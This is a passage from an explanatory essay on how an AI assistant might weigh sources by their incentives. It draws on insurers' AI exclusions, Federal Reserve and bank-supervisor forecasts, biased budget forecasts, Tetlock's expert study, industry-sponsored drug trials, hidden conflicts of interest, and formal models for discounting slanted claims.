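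Underground storage tanks were a risk of the second kind. In about 1990, the Environmental Protection Agency estimated that at least a quarter of America's 1.5 million regulated tanks were leaking. Insurers couldn't tell which ones without inspections, and few offered cover. States set up their own funds, which charged about a tenth of what commercial insurers would have. Taxes on petrol distributors helped finance these funds, so the price difference doesn't show that insurers overstated the risk tenfold. Kunreuther and colleagues thought inspections would make insurers more willing to sell cover, which makes sense if insurers held back mainly because they didn't know which tanks were leaking.

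Insurers talk about AI in a similar way. An executive at the insurer Mosaic called it "too much of a black box" (PYMNTS, *Insurers Uneasy About Covering Corporate AI Risks*). Mosaic covers some software that uses AI but won't insure the risks of large language models. Some exclusions are also so broad that they suggest insurers don't know which uses of AI are dangerous. W.R. Berkley, for example, reportedly proposed excluding any claim that results from any use of AI (The Decoder, *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*).

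Insurers also worry that many customers will suffer losses at once. Lyons gives the example of a badly adjusted AI vision system that passes an entire run of defective products. Suppose 1,000 factories each have a 1% chance each year of losing $1 million. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects about $10 million of claims a year, and claims will exceed $20 million in fewer than one year in 500. If all the factories use the same system and it fails everywhere at once, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. Each factory's risk is the same in both cases, but an insurer with $100 million of capital could cover only the independent losses. An executive at the broker Aon told reporters that the industry could absorb one loss of $400 million but not thousands of correlated claims. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists independent losses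 and a limit on the largest loss among the standard conditions for insuring anything.

The exclusions are still some evidence that insurers expect more claims. AIG told Illinois regulators that claims over generative AI were likely to increase. But AIG was asking permission to use the exclusion, which gave it a reason to stress the danger. Insurers also lose very little by filing exclusions they may never need, and AIG said it had no plans to use this one for now.

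An assistant shouldn't count each of the 2,369 records as a separate judgement about AI, because many insurers adopted wording that ISO drafted. A lawyer quoted by Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, says ISO's clauses set off the wave of AI exclusions.

Some exclusions may just be a way to charge separately for AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) cites a prediction by Munich Re's head of AI insurance that companies will want to buy back the cover they have lost. In Britain, some insurers now state that they cover AI, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*. One is CFC, which added AI to its intellectual property policy in September, as McGee (2026) reports in *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*. The price of such cover would be better evidence than the exclusions,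 but only about the harms it includes, so the price of an intellectual property policy would not be evidence about injuries.

The exclusions should therefore make an assistant less certain about the size of AI's risks and more concerned about many failures happening at once, but they should hardly change its estimate of how often a particular chatbot will cause harm. The exclusions may also persist without any new reason because, as *Underwriting the Agent Economy* points out, insurers that exclude AI don't gain the experience they would need to price its risks.

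### Better access to the facts

Regulators who work from internal data mostly lose very little by being wrong, although the proposal counts them among the sources with a stake in being right. A bank supervisor's salary doesn't depend on whether her forecast of a bank's profits is accurate. Her forecast deserves weight because she can make the bank show her its books, which is a form of competence rather than an incentive.

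The best-known evidence for this advantage comes from the Federal Reserve, whose staff forecast the economy before each meeting on interest rates. Romer and Romer (2000), in *Federal Reserve Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates*, compared the staff's inflation forecasts with those of commercial forecasters. They asked which weights would have best predicted actual inflation:

inflation = a + b × (Federal Reserve forecast) + c × (commercial forecast)

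The best value of b was close to 1, and the best value of c was close to 0. The commercial forecasts therefore added almost nothing for someone who already had the staff's forecast, though they could still be useful to someone who didn't. The staff's forecasts were also unbiased on average.

Those forecasts ended in 1991. D'Agostino and Whelan extended the comparison to 1992–2001 in *Federal Reserve Information During the Great Moderation* and found that most of the Federal Reserve's advantage had disappeared. It still forecast inflation better over very short horizons, but it no longer forecast output better. Both groups also did much worse against simple statistical benchmarks than they had in the earlier period. One possible reason is that inflation had become steadier, which left less for a well-informed forecaster to predict. An advantage that lasts only over short horizons suggests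 better knowledge of the present more than better foresight. An assistant that weighted the Federal Reserve by its record up to 1991 would have trusted it too much ten years later.

Bank supervision allows a comparison between people with access to confidential information and people with money at stake. *Comparing Market and Supervisory Assessments of Bank Performance* (Berger, Davies and Flannery, 2000) used data from 1989 to 1992 to compare the government's confidential assessments of large American banking companies with the judgements of investors in their shares and bonds. Supervisors were generally less accurate than either group of investors at predicting changes in the banks' performance, except when they had recently inspected the bank in person. The 1998 version of the paper says only that supervisors "may be" more accurate after a recent inspection.

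Inspections would explain this pattern. A supervisor who has just read a bank's loan files knows things that investors don't. But investors revise their opinion daily, while the supervisor's report stays the same. *How Might Financial Market Information Be Used for Supervisory Purposes?* warns that the report can quickly become outdated if inspections are infrequent. An assistant should therefore check the date of the inspection, which can be much earlier than the date the regulator published its findings.

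The test was also somewhat unfair to supervisors. Shareholders gain when a bank's profits rise, so they try to predict profits, while a supervisor mainly wants to know whether the bank will fail. Bond investors share that concern, since they lose their money in a failure but gain little from higher profits. Berger and colleagues found that supervisors and bond-rating agencies each had information that would have helped the other. Supervisors and shareholders had much less in common, which suggests they were looking for different things. So supervisors may still have deserved some weight despite being worse at forecasting performance, especially on whether a bank would survive.

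### Optimistic forecasts and unwelcome warnings

The Federal Reserve's staff had little to gain by slanting their forecasts, which they wrote for colleagues who kept them secret for years. Finance ministries publish their budget forecasts, and a forecast that shows plenty of money helps a minister who wants to cut taxes or raise spending.

*Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (Frankel, 2011) examines official forecasts from 33 countries. On average, governments were too optimistic about both growth and their budgets, more so during booms and over longer horizons. Forecasts overstated the budget balance by an average of 0.2% of GDP one year ahead, 0.8% two years ahead and 1.5% three years ahead, according to Frankel's figures as charted in de Rugy's *Excessive Optimism in Official Budget Forecasts*.

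An average error doesn't prove that anyone slanted a forecast, because honest forecasters can also mistake a boom for a lasting trend. Forecasts from the euro countries, whose rules limited deficits to 3% of GDP, give some evidence of slanting. *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts* reports that, every year until the crisis of 2010, most of those with deficits above the limit forecast that they would soon be below it. Having such a rule made forecasts more optimistic. This is what we would expect if governments wanted to appear to comply, since the rule gave them a new reason to publish a low deficit forecast without increasing the reward for an honest one.

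From 2000, Chile had independent panels of experts estimate the long-run trends behind its budget, and Frankel found that its official forecasts were not too optimistic, even in booms. Chile is only one country, and its governments may have been unusually careful even without the panels. Still, its experience supports checking who produced an official forecast, because two forecasts published by the same government can come from people with very different incentives.

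Supervisors face other temptations, of which the best known is *capture*, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Florida's record is consistent with capture, but also with more ordinary explanations. Sastry and colleagues found that the state had become less likely over time to examine its insurers' finances and to make them correct their accounts. It didn't examine the weaker Demotech insurers significantly more often than the others. Officials may have been short of staff, or reluctant to find fault with companies they needed. They needed them because the state's own insurer of last resort had grown too large, and Florida was paying private companies up to $100 for each policy they took over. Over 95% of the companies that took over policies were Demotech insurers.

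Warnings can also cause harm. If a supervisor announces that a bank is weak, depositors may withdraw their money and cause the failure she feared. Regulators therefore sometimes have good reasons to keep quiet, so it is a mistake to take their silence as reassurance.

Officials can also pressure others to keep quiet. In 2022, the Miami Herald reported, Governor Ron DeSantis's administration accused Demotech, the agency whose ratings were too generous by AM Best's standard, of threatening to downgrade 17 insurers. The downgrades could have left a million Floridians looking for new cover while DeSantis was running for re-election. The state's chief financial officer called Demotech a "rogue ratings agency" but produced no evidence that it had done anything improper.

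The wish to avoid blame can also make a regulator quicker to raise alarms. People will blame a food-safety agency for an outbreak it didn't warn them about, but few will remember a warning that proved unnecessary. We can guess which way an agency leans by asking which of its possible mistakes newspapers would report.

### What reaches the public

An assistant usually can't read the documents that gave regulators their advantage in these studies. The Federal Reserve releases its staff forecasts after about five years, so an assistant asked in December 2026 about the next year's inflation can't use the staff's current forecast. Bank supervisors keep their ratings confidential. Instead, the assistant finds speeches and press releases that officials wrote knowing markets and voters would read them.

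Sometimes regulated companies can decide which of their data the public sees. Florida makes home insurers report their business in each county, and it published all of the reports from 2009 to 2013. A court then allowed companies to keep theirs private as trade secrets. State Farm's Florida company disappeared from the public data in 2014, three more companies in 2017 and another 19 in 2019. The missing companies accounted for less than 10% of premiums before 2018 but more than 36% from 2019. The state still had all of the reports, but anyone using the public data could study only the companies that hadn't withheld theirs.

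The absence of a warning is more reassuring when the regulator regularly warns the public about troubled insurers. Suppose one insurer in ten is in trouble, and the regulator never issues a false warning. If it warns the public about half of the troubled insurers, an insurer without a warning has a 5.3% chance of being in trouble. If it warns about only one in ten of them, the chance is 9.1%, barely below the original 10%. An assistant that finds no warning on a regulator's website should therefore check how many warnings the regulator has ever published.

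Regulators can reveal more through their actions than through their statements. Romer and Romer found that commercial forecasters revised their inflation forecasts after the Federal Reserve changed interest rates, apparently because they inferred something from the change about what the Fed knew. An outsider can respond to such a decision on the same day, without waiting five years for the Fed's internal forecast to be released. But a decision also reflects what officials want to achieve, so it is only a rough guide to what they believe.

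Insurers have to show customers a price and honour it, so the price is a more honest disclosure than most official statements. But they usually keep the claims data and the calculation private, so a reader can't separate the expected loss from the margin for uncertainty. An insurer also knows mainly about its own customers, while a regulator can inspect a whole industry. The price is probably the better evidence about a common, familiar loss, such as a car accident, but a recent inspection is better evidence of whether a particular bank or insurer is sound, if the regulator publishes what it found.

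Sometimes neither helps, as with Magnolia, an insurer that opened in Florida in April 2008. That month, Demotech gave it an A, meaning "exceptional", and the state allowed it to take over policies from the insurer of last resort. By the end of the year it had taken more than 100,000, many of them in the riskiest coastal counties. An assistant that looked it up then would have found the A and the state's approval, but Magnolia had paid for the rating and the state wanted to be rid of the policies. Magnolia had expected to pay 25% of its premiums in claims but paid 47%, and the state liquidated it in April 2010. When Sastry and colleagues applied AM Best's standard to the kind of figures insurers must file every year, Magnolia got a B−, too low for Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac to accept.

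## When an author's motive is a reason to discount a claim

Anyone who looked into Magnolia's rating could have learned that Magnolia had paid for it. Commentators and researchers have motives too, but readers often can't discover them. This is relevant to the second premise, that a reader can find out what a source has at stake, and to the third, that knowing it adds to the other evidence.

### Famous experts and their forecasts

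Before the Good Judgment Project, Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years collecting forecasts from 284 experts (the figure in Reason's *Expert Predictions Often Aren't*), including economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. For each question, they divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, according to jasoncollins.blog's *Expert Political judgment*. Counting each outcome as a separate prediction probably explains why the Journal of Accountancy reports 82,361 predictions, about three times the 28,000 in some other accounts.

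Tetlock and Dan Gardner wrote in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Cato Unbound, 2011) that the average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a simple rule that predicted more of the same. In *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* (Knowledge at Wharton), Tetlock says that when experts were 90% confident, they were right about 70% of the time. Such forecasts have a Brier score of 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25, the same as answering 50% every time.

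The economist Bryan Caplan objects in *Tackling Tetlock* (Bet On It) that the study left out questions the experts would have found too easy. The study therefore shows that experts are overconfident about controversial questions, but provides little evidence about matters they agree on. This objection is fair, though an assistant mostly has to weigh sources on controversial questions.

According to CNN Money's *Ditch the 'Experts'* (2006), fame was the only consistent marker of worse forecasts. Tetlock attributes this to how experts think. "Hedgehogs" explain most things by one big idea and sound certain, while "foxes" draw on many ideas and qualify their claims. Hedgehogs are more entertaining on television, though they forecast less accurately. The link between thinking style and fame is fairly weak, however. In *Expert political judgment* (Tetlock, 2006), the correlation between balanced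 thinking and staying out of the limelight is 0.28, so one accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the other. Tetlock also thinks the influence runs both ways, because overconfident experts may both attract attention and seek it.

Tetlock never varied what the experts stood to lose, so his study doesn't show that pundits are wrong because they face no penalty for it, though it is often cited as proof. The experts were also anonymous, so the famous ones couldn't get on television by exaggerating to him. Their overconfidence was probably sincere, or at least a habit. This suggests that the media's preference for confidence works largely by selecting who gets heard, much as the job market promoted optimistic stock analysts. An assistant that searches the web will mostly find experts whom journalists have selected. It shouldn't count their fame in their favour, but a correlation this weak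 hardly justifies a large penalty.

### Refuting an argument and trusting a report

Suppose an economist argues that a merger between two airlines would lower fares, and a critic replies that one of the airlines pays the economist. Philosophers call this reply an ad hominem fallacy, because the payment has no bearing on whether the economist's premises are true or whether the conclusion follows from them. If a motive could refute a conclusion, it would also refute the opposite conclusion when an economist paid by a rival airline argued for it, but the two conclusions can't both be false.

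An author's motive is not a reason to discount an argument that the reader can check. The National contrasts a mathematical proof, which readers can verify whoever wrote it, with an analysis of data that only the author can see. Goldman similarly distinguishes *exoteric* statements, which a novice can check, from *esoteric* ones, which only experts can. Suppose an economist is paid to argue for an airline merger. If she says that fares fell after three earlier mergers, anyone can look up the fares. If she says that the airline's confidential accounts promise savings of 8%, the reader has only her word. The reader then needs to know whether she would say this even if it were false, and her fee is evidence about that.

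Discounting a claim can at most reduce its weight to zero. Someone who thought the chance of lower fares was 50% before hearing the economist, and then ignores her completely, should still think it is 50%. Dropping to 30% because she was paid would repeat the fallacy, unless her client's choice to hire an advocate is itself evidence against lower fares.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* describes two ways to settle a disagreement between experts, assessing the issue and assessing the people. Goldman chose to assess the people because novices are bad at assessing the issue. An AI assistant is less of a novice than most of its users, since it can often check the statistics or find the three earlier mergers itself. As models improve, an author's motive should matter less in how they judge published arguments, but it will matter as much as ever for the airline's accounts,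 which they can't check.

Goldman gives motive a modest place among his five kinds of evidence. He thinks a novice should prefer the unbiased expert if there is excellent evidence of bias in one, none in the other, and no other basis for choosing. Track records may be the best evidence, and novices can use them because many claims that only experts can assess at first can later be checked by anyone. Few people can work out today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens.

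Interests also affect how much the other kinds of evidence are worth. Coaching can make a paid witness look well informed in a debate. And agreement between experts counts for less when they share an interest. Suppose expert X asserts a claim H and expert Y agrees. Goldman shows that Y's agreement adds support only if

P(Y agrees | X asserts H, and H is true) > P(Y agrees | X asserts H, and H is false)

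A follower who repeats whatever a guru teaches fails this test, because he would agree whether or not the guru was right. Ten consultants who all work for the same manufacturer might fail it for the same reason.

### What sponsorship predicts

Medical research offers the best test of whether knowing an author's motive helps in judging a claim beyond what the other evidence shows, because thousands of trials use similar methods but differ in who paid for them. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of studies with non-profit sponsors and 5% of those with company sponsors.

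*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., Cochrane, 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report favourable results on effectiveness (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). At that ratio, if 50 in 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 64 in 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions (1.19 to 1.51). The ratio for favourable results on harms was 1.37, but it came from four papers and was too imprecise to mean much. Conclusions matched the results less often in sponsored studies, which suggests that some of the slant is in the wording.

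The sponsored studies looked no worse on the standard checks for bias, and looked better on blinding (hiding who gets which treatment). A reader who assessed only the visible quality of each study would have missed the difference. This is good evidence for the third premise, although companies may simply sponsor drugs that work better.

*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compares trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs against the same alternatives. Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, funded 14 trials comparing it with Prozac, and Effexor performed better in 12 of them. It performed better in only one of three trials with other funding. Across all the drugs, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its maker sponsored the trial, with its average advantage rising from 0.35 to 0.52 standard deviations.

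Most of this came from which trials companies published, and little from how they designed them, at least as far as Oostrom could observe. Suppose two drugs are equally good and a company runs ten trials, of which five happen to favour its drug. If it publishes those five and one of the others, five of the six published trials favour the drug, even though nobody has falsified anything and each trial would pass an inspection.

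In this case the sponsor's name is useful mainly as a sign that other trials may be missing, so it is less useful to an assistant that can find those trials. Oostrom found that the effect was smaller after medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials before starting them, although other rules and habits changed in the same years.

A study's method matters too. *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues, 2025) combined medical reviews from 1998 to 2023. In observational studies, where researchers make many choices about whom to compare and how, the odds of a significant result favouring the sponsor were 22.4 times as high when industry funded the study. In randomised trials the difference was much smaller. A single discount for all industry-funded studies would therefore be far too large for randomised trials or far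 too small for observational studies.

### Whether doctors discount too much

Doctors seem to apply nearly the same discount throughout. In 2012, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues asked 269 American internists to judge summaries of trials of three made-up drugs. NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) describes how the researchers randomly varied each trial's rigor and its funding statement, which named a drug company, named the National Institutes of Health (NIH), or was missing.

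The doctors could tell how rigorous a trial was, and said they would be 36% less likely to prescribe a drug tested in a low-rigour trial than one tested in a medium-rigour trial. But company funding put them off almost as much. They were 32% less likely to prescribe a drug when a company had paid for the trial than when the summary gave no funder, and half as willing as when the NIH had paid, according to MDedge. Company funding reduced their willingness to prescribe by about the same amount whether the trial was rigorous or sloppy.

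An accompanying editorial, "Believe the data", deplored this, though NEJM Clinician replied that past events had given doctors reason for scepticism. Companies can publish a rigorous trial and withhold others with less favourable results, so a doctor who reads one summary is right to discount even a rigorous trial somewhat. But rigour limits how far a sponsor can skew the trial itself, so the discount should be smaller for a rigorous one. Discounting too much also wastes evidence, because industry funds an estimated 70% of clinical trials, and a reader who ignored them would lose most of what is available.

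How doctors behave at work is less clear. The internists knew that the trials were invented and that the researchers were studying funding disclosure, so they may have shown more suspicion than usual. A randomised study of Dutch psychiatrists, *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, found that disclosing industry funding made no difference to how they rated a trial. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* found no evidence that disclosure had a large effect on general practitioners.

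Barrios and colleagues surveyed economists and a representative sample of Americans, who discounted findings more selectively. On average, learning of a conflict of interest cut their trust in a finding by 28%. Trust fell by 52% when a company had supplied private data and kept the right to review the paper, but rose by 12% when the company had waived that right. Respondents were right to react to how much the sponsor could control and how much others could check. The size of the payment mattered surprisingly little. A $10,000 consulting fee cut trust by 37%, and a $1 million fee cut it by 44%.

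### Motives that readers cannot see

Readers can discount a claim because of who paid for it only if they know who paid. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) checked 295 articles about social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They searched public records for funding, joint work or employment that linked the authors to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft within the period for which each journal requires disclosure. They found ties for 49% of the articles, but only 20% disclosed one anywhere in the text.

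Of the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had ties. The declaration should therefore lower a reader's estimate of the chance of ties only slightly, from 49% to 42%. The true figures are probably higher. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared journal editors' CVs with the public records, the records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor.

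A tie isn't necessarily a motive, since it can be a paper written with a Google employee three years earlier. Bak-Coleman and colleagues didn't test whether the tied articles reached friendlier conclusions, but they did find that ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how the platforms work. Companies may have steered researchers towards users' behaviour, or may have supported people who already studied it. In either case, discounting each article wouldn't help much, because every one of them could be correct and an assistant that read them all could still conclude that the problem lies mostly with users. The tied articles also received about twice as much attention, so a search engine that ranks pages by links would probably put them near the top.

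Disclosure works better in some fields. *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Propensity Score-Matched Studies* looked at 283 authors of research on drugs for inflammatory bowel disease. Of the 116 with relevant payments, 77% disclosed all of them and 13% disclosed none. American drug companies must report their payments to doctors, so readers can look up the payments even if an author doesn't disclose them.

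If an assistant discounts claims only when their authors admit a conflict of interest, it rewards authors who hide theirs. When it can't check for conflicts, it could instead assume the average level for the field. That would be unfair to independent researchers, but they already suffer some of this unfairness. Only 2% of the economists surveyed by Barrios and colleagues thought that their profession discloses its conflicts properly. Guerrero cautions that lacking a good reason to trust someone's sincerity is not always the same as having a good reason to distrust it.

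Many motives never appear on a disclosure form. Economists at central banks report larger benefits from central banks' bond-buying than other economists do, according to a 2021 study that Barrios and colleagues cite. Even if nobody paid them for that result, they may believe in their employer's policy, hope for promotion, or have taken the job because they already agreed with the policy. Goldman worries most about biases that a whole field shares, because then the other experts a novice might consult have the same bias.

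Readers are also poor judges of such motives, because they have their own. In the survey by Barrios and colleagues, an author's politics reduced trust by 17% on average, but the effect depended heavily on whether the reader supported the other party. Economists who study competition were more forgiving than finance specialists when the author was an expert witness in antitrust cases, and less forgiving when the author was a financial consultant. The Dutch psychiatrists who saw drug company representatives or took company money found the trial more credible. An assistant that learns from people's writing which motives to suspect could easily learn these prejudices too.

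### Rival sellers and valued reputations

A critic who sells a competing product has as much reason to slant a claim as the seller does. The gap Oostrom found was larger when she compared only industry-funded trials, where each company's trials tend to favor its own drug. ProMarket describes two such trials. The maker of the antidepressant venlafaxine found it significantly more effective than sertraline. Sertraline's maker found the two equally effective but recommended sertraline for its milder side effects.

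These trials are still useful because even sertraline's maker didn't report that its drug worked better, so sertraline now seems unlikely to be the better drug. The two could be equally effective, or venlafaxine could be better. Rivals are also useful because they will pay to look for faults that nobody else has a reason to look for. An assistant can follow up a specific fault that a rival reports while giving little weight to the rival's overall verdict.

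The motives of a commentator with a valued reputation are harder to judge, because they depend on what the reputation is for. Goldman gives the example of an expert whom defence lawyers hire regularly, and who protects her reputation by testifying strongly for the defence. A columnist whose readers pay for bold predictions is in a similar position. Reputation gives a commentator a stake in accuracy only if the audience can see the mistakes and cares about them. Tetlock and Gardner suggested that advocates state in advance which outcomes would make them admit they were wrong. An assistant can at least check whether a commentator has ever made such a statement.

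### Admissions against interest

Merck ran a trial to show that its painkiller Vioxx caused fewer stomach problems than an older drug. According to Oostrom, Merck's chief scientist described the trial as one of several "small marketing studies which are intellectually redundant". This remark would deserve little weight if it came from a competitor, but Merck's chief scientist knew the trials well and had good reason to describe them more kindly.

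Courts and historians have long given extra credit to statements that hurt the speaker. A simple case shows where the extra credit comes from. Suppose 100 products have a fault and 100 don't, and tests give these results:

| Test result | Faulty products | Sound products |
|---|---|---|
| Clear sign of a fault | 50 | 1 |
| Weak sign of a fault | 40 | 9 |
| No sign | 10 | 90 |

An independent laboratory reports a fault whenever it sees any sign of one. Of the 100 faults it reports, 90 are real. The manufacturers run the same tests but admit a fault only when the sign is clear. Of the 51 faults they admit, 50 are real, so an admission is right 98% of the time. Their reassurances are much less reliable than the laboratory's. Of the 149 products the manufacturers call sound, 34% are faulty, compared with 10% of those the laboratory clears.

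The admission is more convincing because a manufacturer needs stronger evidence to make it. The harm it does to the manufacturer isn't enough by itself to make it more convincing. If manufacturers tossed a coin whenever they saw any sign of a fault to decide whether to admit it, they would admit 45 real faults and 5 imaginary ones. An admission would then be right 90% of the time, the same as the laboratory's report.

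An assistant also has to check that the admission goes against the speaker's interest. When an insurer is asking a regulator to approve higher prices, warning of heavy losses serves its interest. A company may concede a small fault so that people believe its denial of a larger one, or announce a fault the day before a newspaper reports it. In the last case the admission is probably true, but the company's earlier silence was not evidence that the product was safe.

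## How to turn knowledge of incentives into a weight

A manufacturer's admission of a fault is convincing because manufacturers rarely admit to faults that don't exist. A listener can ask of any source how likely the speaker would be to make the same claim if it weren't true. *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication* (Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths, 2024) turned that question into a formula.

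### A rational listener

Suppose someone recommends a credit card. If the listener takes an action *a*, such as signing up, the listener gets a reward R_L(a) and the speaker gets a reward R_S(a), which might be a referral bonus. The speaker's benevolence, λ, runs from 0 if she cares only about herself to 1 if she cares only about the listener. She wants the listener to take actions with a high joint reward:

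R_joint(a) = λ R_L(a) + (1 − λ) R_S(a)

She then chooses her words, *u*, with probability

P(u) ∝ exp[β × Σ R_joint(a) π(a | u)]

Here π(a | u) is the chance that a listener who took her words at face value would do *a* after hearing *u*. The sum over all actions is therefore the joint reward she can expect from saying *u*. The number β measures how reliably she picks the words that serve her purpose. (The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the probabilities of everything she might say have to add up to 1.)

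The actual listener is warier, and reasons backwards from her words to his own reward:

P(R_L | u) ∝ P(u | R_L, R_S, λ) P(R_L) P(R_S) P(λ)

The last three terms are his prior beliefs about his reward, her reward and her benevolence. If he isn't sure about her bonus or her benevolence, he averages over the possibilities.

For example, suppose there are two cards, A and B, and one is better for the listener, with even odds on which. The speaker knows which it is and recommends A. Let the better card be worth 1 to the listener, let her bonus for A be worth 1 to her, and set λ = 0.5 and β = 5. If A is the better card, its joint reward is 1 and B's is 0, so she recommends A 99% of the time. If B is better, both cards have a joint reward of 0.5, so she recommends A half the time. The chance that A is better is therefore 0.99/(0.99 + 0.50), or 67%. The same calculation for other speakers gives:

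| Speaker's benevolence (λ) | Chance that A is better, no bonus | Chance that A is better, bonus for A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 73% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 92% | 67% |
| 0.8 | 98% | 95% |

The bonus hardly matters when the speaker is benevolent, but it makes the recommendation almost worthless when she is selfish. Oktar and colleagues compare this to seeing water on a window and then noticing that the sprinkler is on. The sprinkler explains the water, so rain becomes less likely, even if someone turns the sprinkler on at random. Advice against the speaker's interest also gets extra weight in the model. If the speaker with λ = 0.5 recommends B despite her bonus for A, the chance that B is better is 99%.

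A bonus can also make the advice more believable, if the speaker gains most when the listener does. Suppose that, before the speaker says anything, A is 90% likely to be better for the listener if it carries a large bonus and 10% likely if it carries none. With λ = 0.5, her recommendation raises the listener's belief that A is better to 95% with the bonus and 57% without it.

In the two experiments in *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice*, this model's predictions closely matched people's average judgements, with correlations of at least 0.94 in every scenario. In the first experiment, a much cruder rule, benevolence minus bonus, did about as well. That rule failed in the second experiment, where adviser and participant both gained and larger bonuses raised trust. The researchers had explained the shared pay-offs and excluded 83 people who still misunderstood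 them, so the result shows how people reason once they know who gains what.

An assistant would find the model hard to apply directly. It would need values for λ and β, which the researchers partly fitted to their participants' answers. The speaker in the model knows which card is better, so the model covers motive but not competence. She also expects the listener to take her at face value, while many advocates expect suspicion and adjust what they say. The model is more useful as a standard for judging a listener's reactions, and *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses it that way to test language models.

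### Subtracting a slant

Many disputed claims are numbers, and a simpler rule applies to them. Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues developed it for combining medical studies in *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* (2009). The rule is to subtract the estimated bias from a study's result and, if the size of the bias is uncertain, to also give the study less weight.

Let *x* be a source's claim, *m* its expected slant, *s* the standard deviation of its ordinary errors, and *u* the standard deviation of our uncertainty about the slant. Then

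corrected claim = x − m

weight = 1/(s² + u²)

The estimate is the average of the corrected claims, using these weights. If the errors are independent, no other weighted average of these claims has a smaller expected squared error.

Suppose a user asks how much damage floods will do to a town over the next ten years. A university hydrologist says $40 million. An insurer says $55 million, and we know its figures run $10 million high because they include a safety margin. A group campaigning for a flood wall says $80 million, and we have no idea how far it slants its figures. Apart from any bias, each source's estimates are typically off by about $10 million.

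| Source | Claim ($ million) | Corrected claim | Ordinary error (s) | Uncertainty about slant (u) | Weight | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrologist | 40 | 40 | 10 | 0 | 1/100 | 47.6% |
| Insurer | 55 | 45 | 10 | 0 | 1/100 | 47.6% |
| Campaign | 80 | 80 | 10 | 30 | 1/1,000 | 4.8% |

The weighted estimate is $44 million, while a plain average of the three claims is $58 million. If our figures for the errors are right, the weighted estimate will typically be off by about $7 million and the plain average by $12 million.

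The insurer keeps its full weight even though we know its figure is slanted, because we can subtract a slant of known size. An assistant that halved the insurer's weight instead of subtracting the $10 million would get $47 million. Turner and colleagues make a similar objection to weighting studies by quality scores, which don't account for the direction of a bias.

We know the direction of the campaign's slant, since a group that wants a flood wall has no reason to play down floods, but correcting for it hardly changes the estimate here. If we guess that the campaign's figure is $20 million too high and remain just as unsure about it, the estimate only falls from $44 million to $43 million.

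Uncertainty about the size of a bias can matter more than the correction for it. Turner and colleagues reanalysed research on an injection for pregnant women with Rhesus-negative blood. An official appraisal had found 11 relevant studies but based its main conclusions on two. Turner and colleagues combined eight, adjusting each for assessors' estimates of its biases. The adjustment made the treatment look about 10% more effective but almost tripled the variance, widening the margin of error by about 70%.

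Subtraction doesn't work on every kind of slant. In *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance*, Fang, Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an investigator with drug-company funding who truthfully reports that some patients improved but omits that most did not. The report contains no wrong number to correct, so the listener has to ask what the investigator would have said if most patients had improved. This is the same question as in Oktar's model.

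### What a track record replaces

Now suppose we find 20 of the campaign's past damage estimates and compare them with the actual damage. On average they were $30 million too high. After we subtract that, the remaining errors have a standard deviation of $10 million. We therefore correct the campaign's $80 million claim to $50 million. With 20 estimates, we know the average slant to within about $2 million, so the corrected claim gets 95% of the hydrologist's weight.

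The new estimate is $45 million, almost the same as before, but its typical error has fallen from about $7 million to $6 million. We gained a third useful source without learning anything more about the campaign's motives.

Even a short record helps a lot. If we start out as unsure about the slant as before and score the campaign's past claims one at a time, its weight grows like this:

| Past claims scored | Campaign's weight, compared with the hydrologist's |
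|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 53% |
| 5 | 84% |
| 20 | 95% |

This assumes that the slant stays the same and that we know the size of the ordinary errors, so real records will be less informative. But a good record replaces most of what we could learn from incentives, because it measures the slant, which incentives only let us guess. Incentives matter most for claims that nobody has scored, such as those of a new author or an established one whose claims are always too vague to check.

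Other evidence can partly substitute for a track record. *The forecasting proficiency test*, a post on the blog Telling the Future, describes ways of evaluating forecasters before their questions resolve, which have worked almost as well as scoring them against the results. It also describes a short test that predicts more than 60% of the variation in people's forecasting performance elsewhere. An assistant could learn from such a test that the campaign's analyst is good at forecasting, but not whether she reports her forecasts honestly when her employer wants a wall.

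A record can also mislead if the stakes differed between questions. Suppose ten of the campaign's 20 past estimates were for towns where it wanted a wall, and these averaged $60 million too high. The other ten were for towns where it wanted nothing, and these were right on average. The overall slant is still $30 million, but subtracting $30 million is wrong for both kinds of town. For a town where the campaign wants a wall, the right correction is $60 million, which turns an estimate of $80 million into $20 million.

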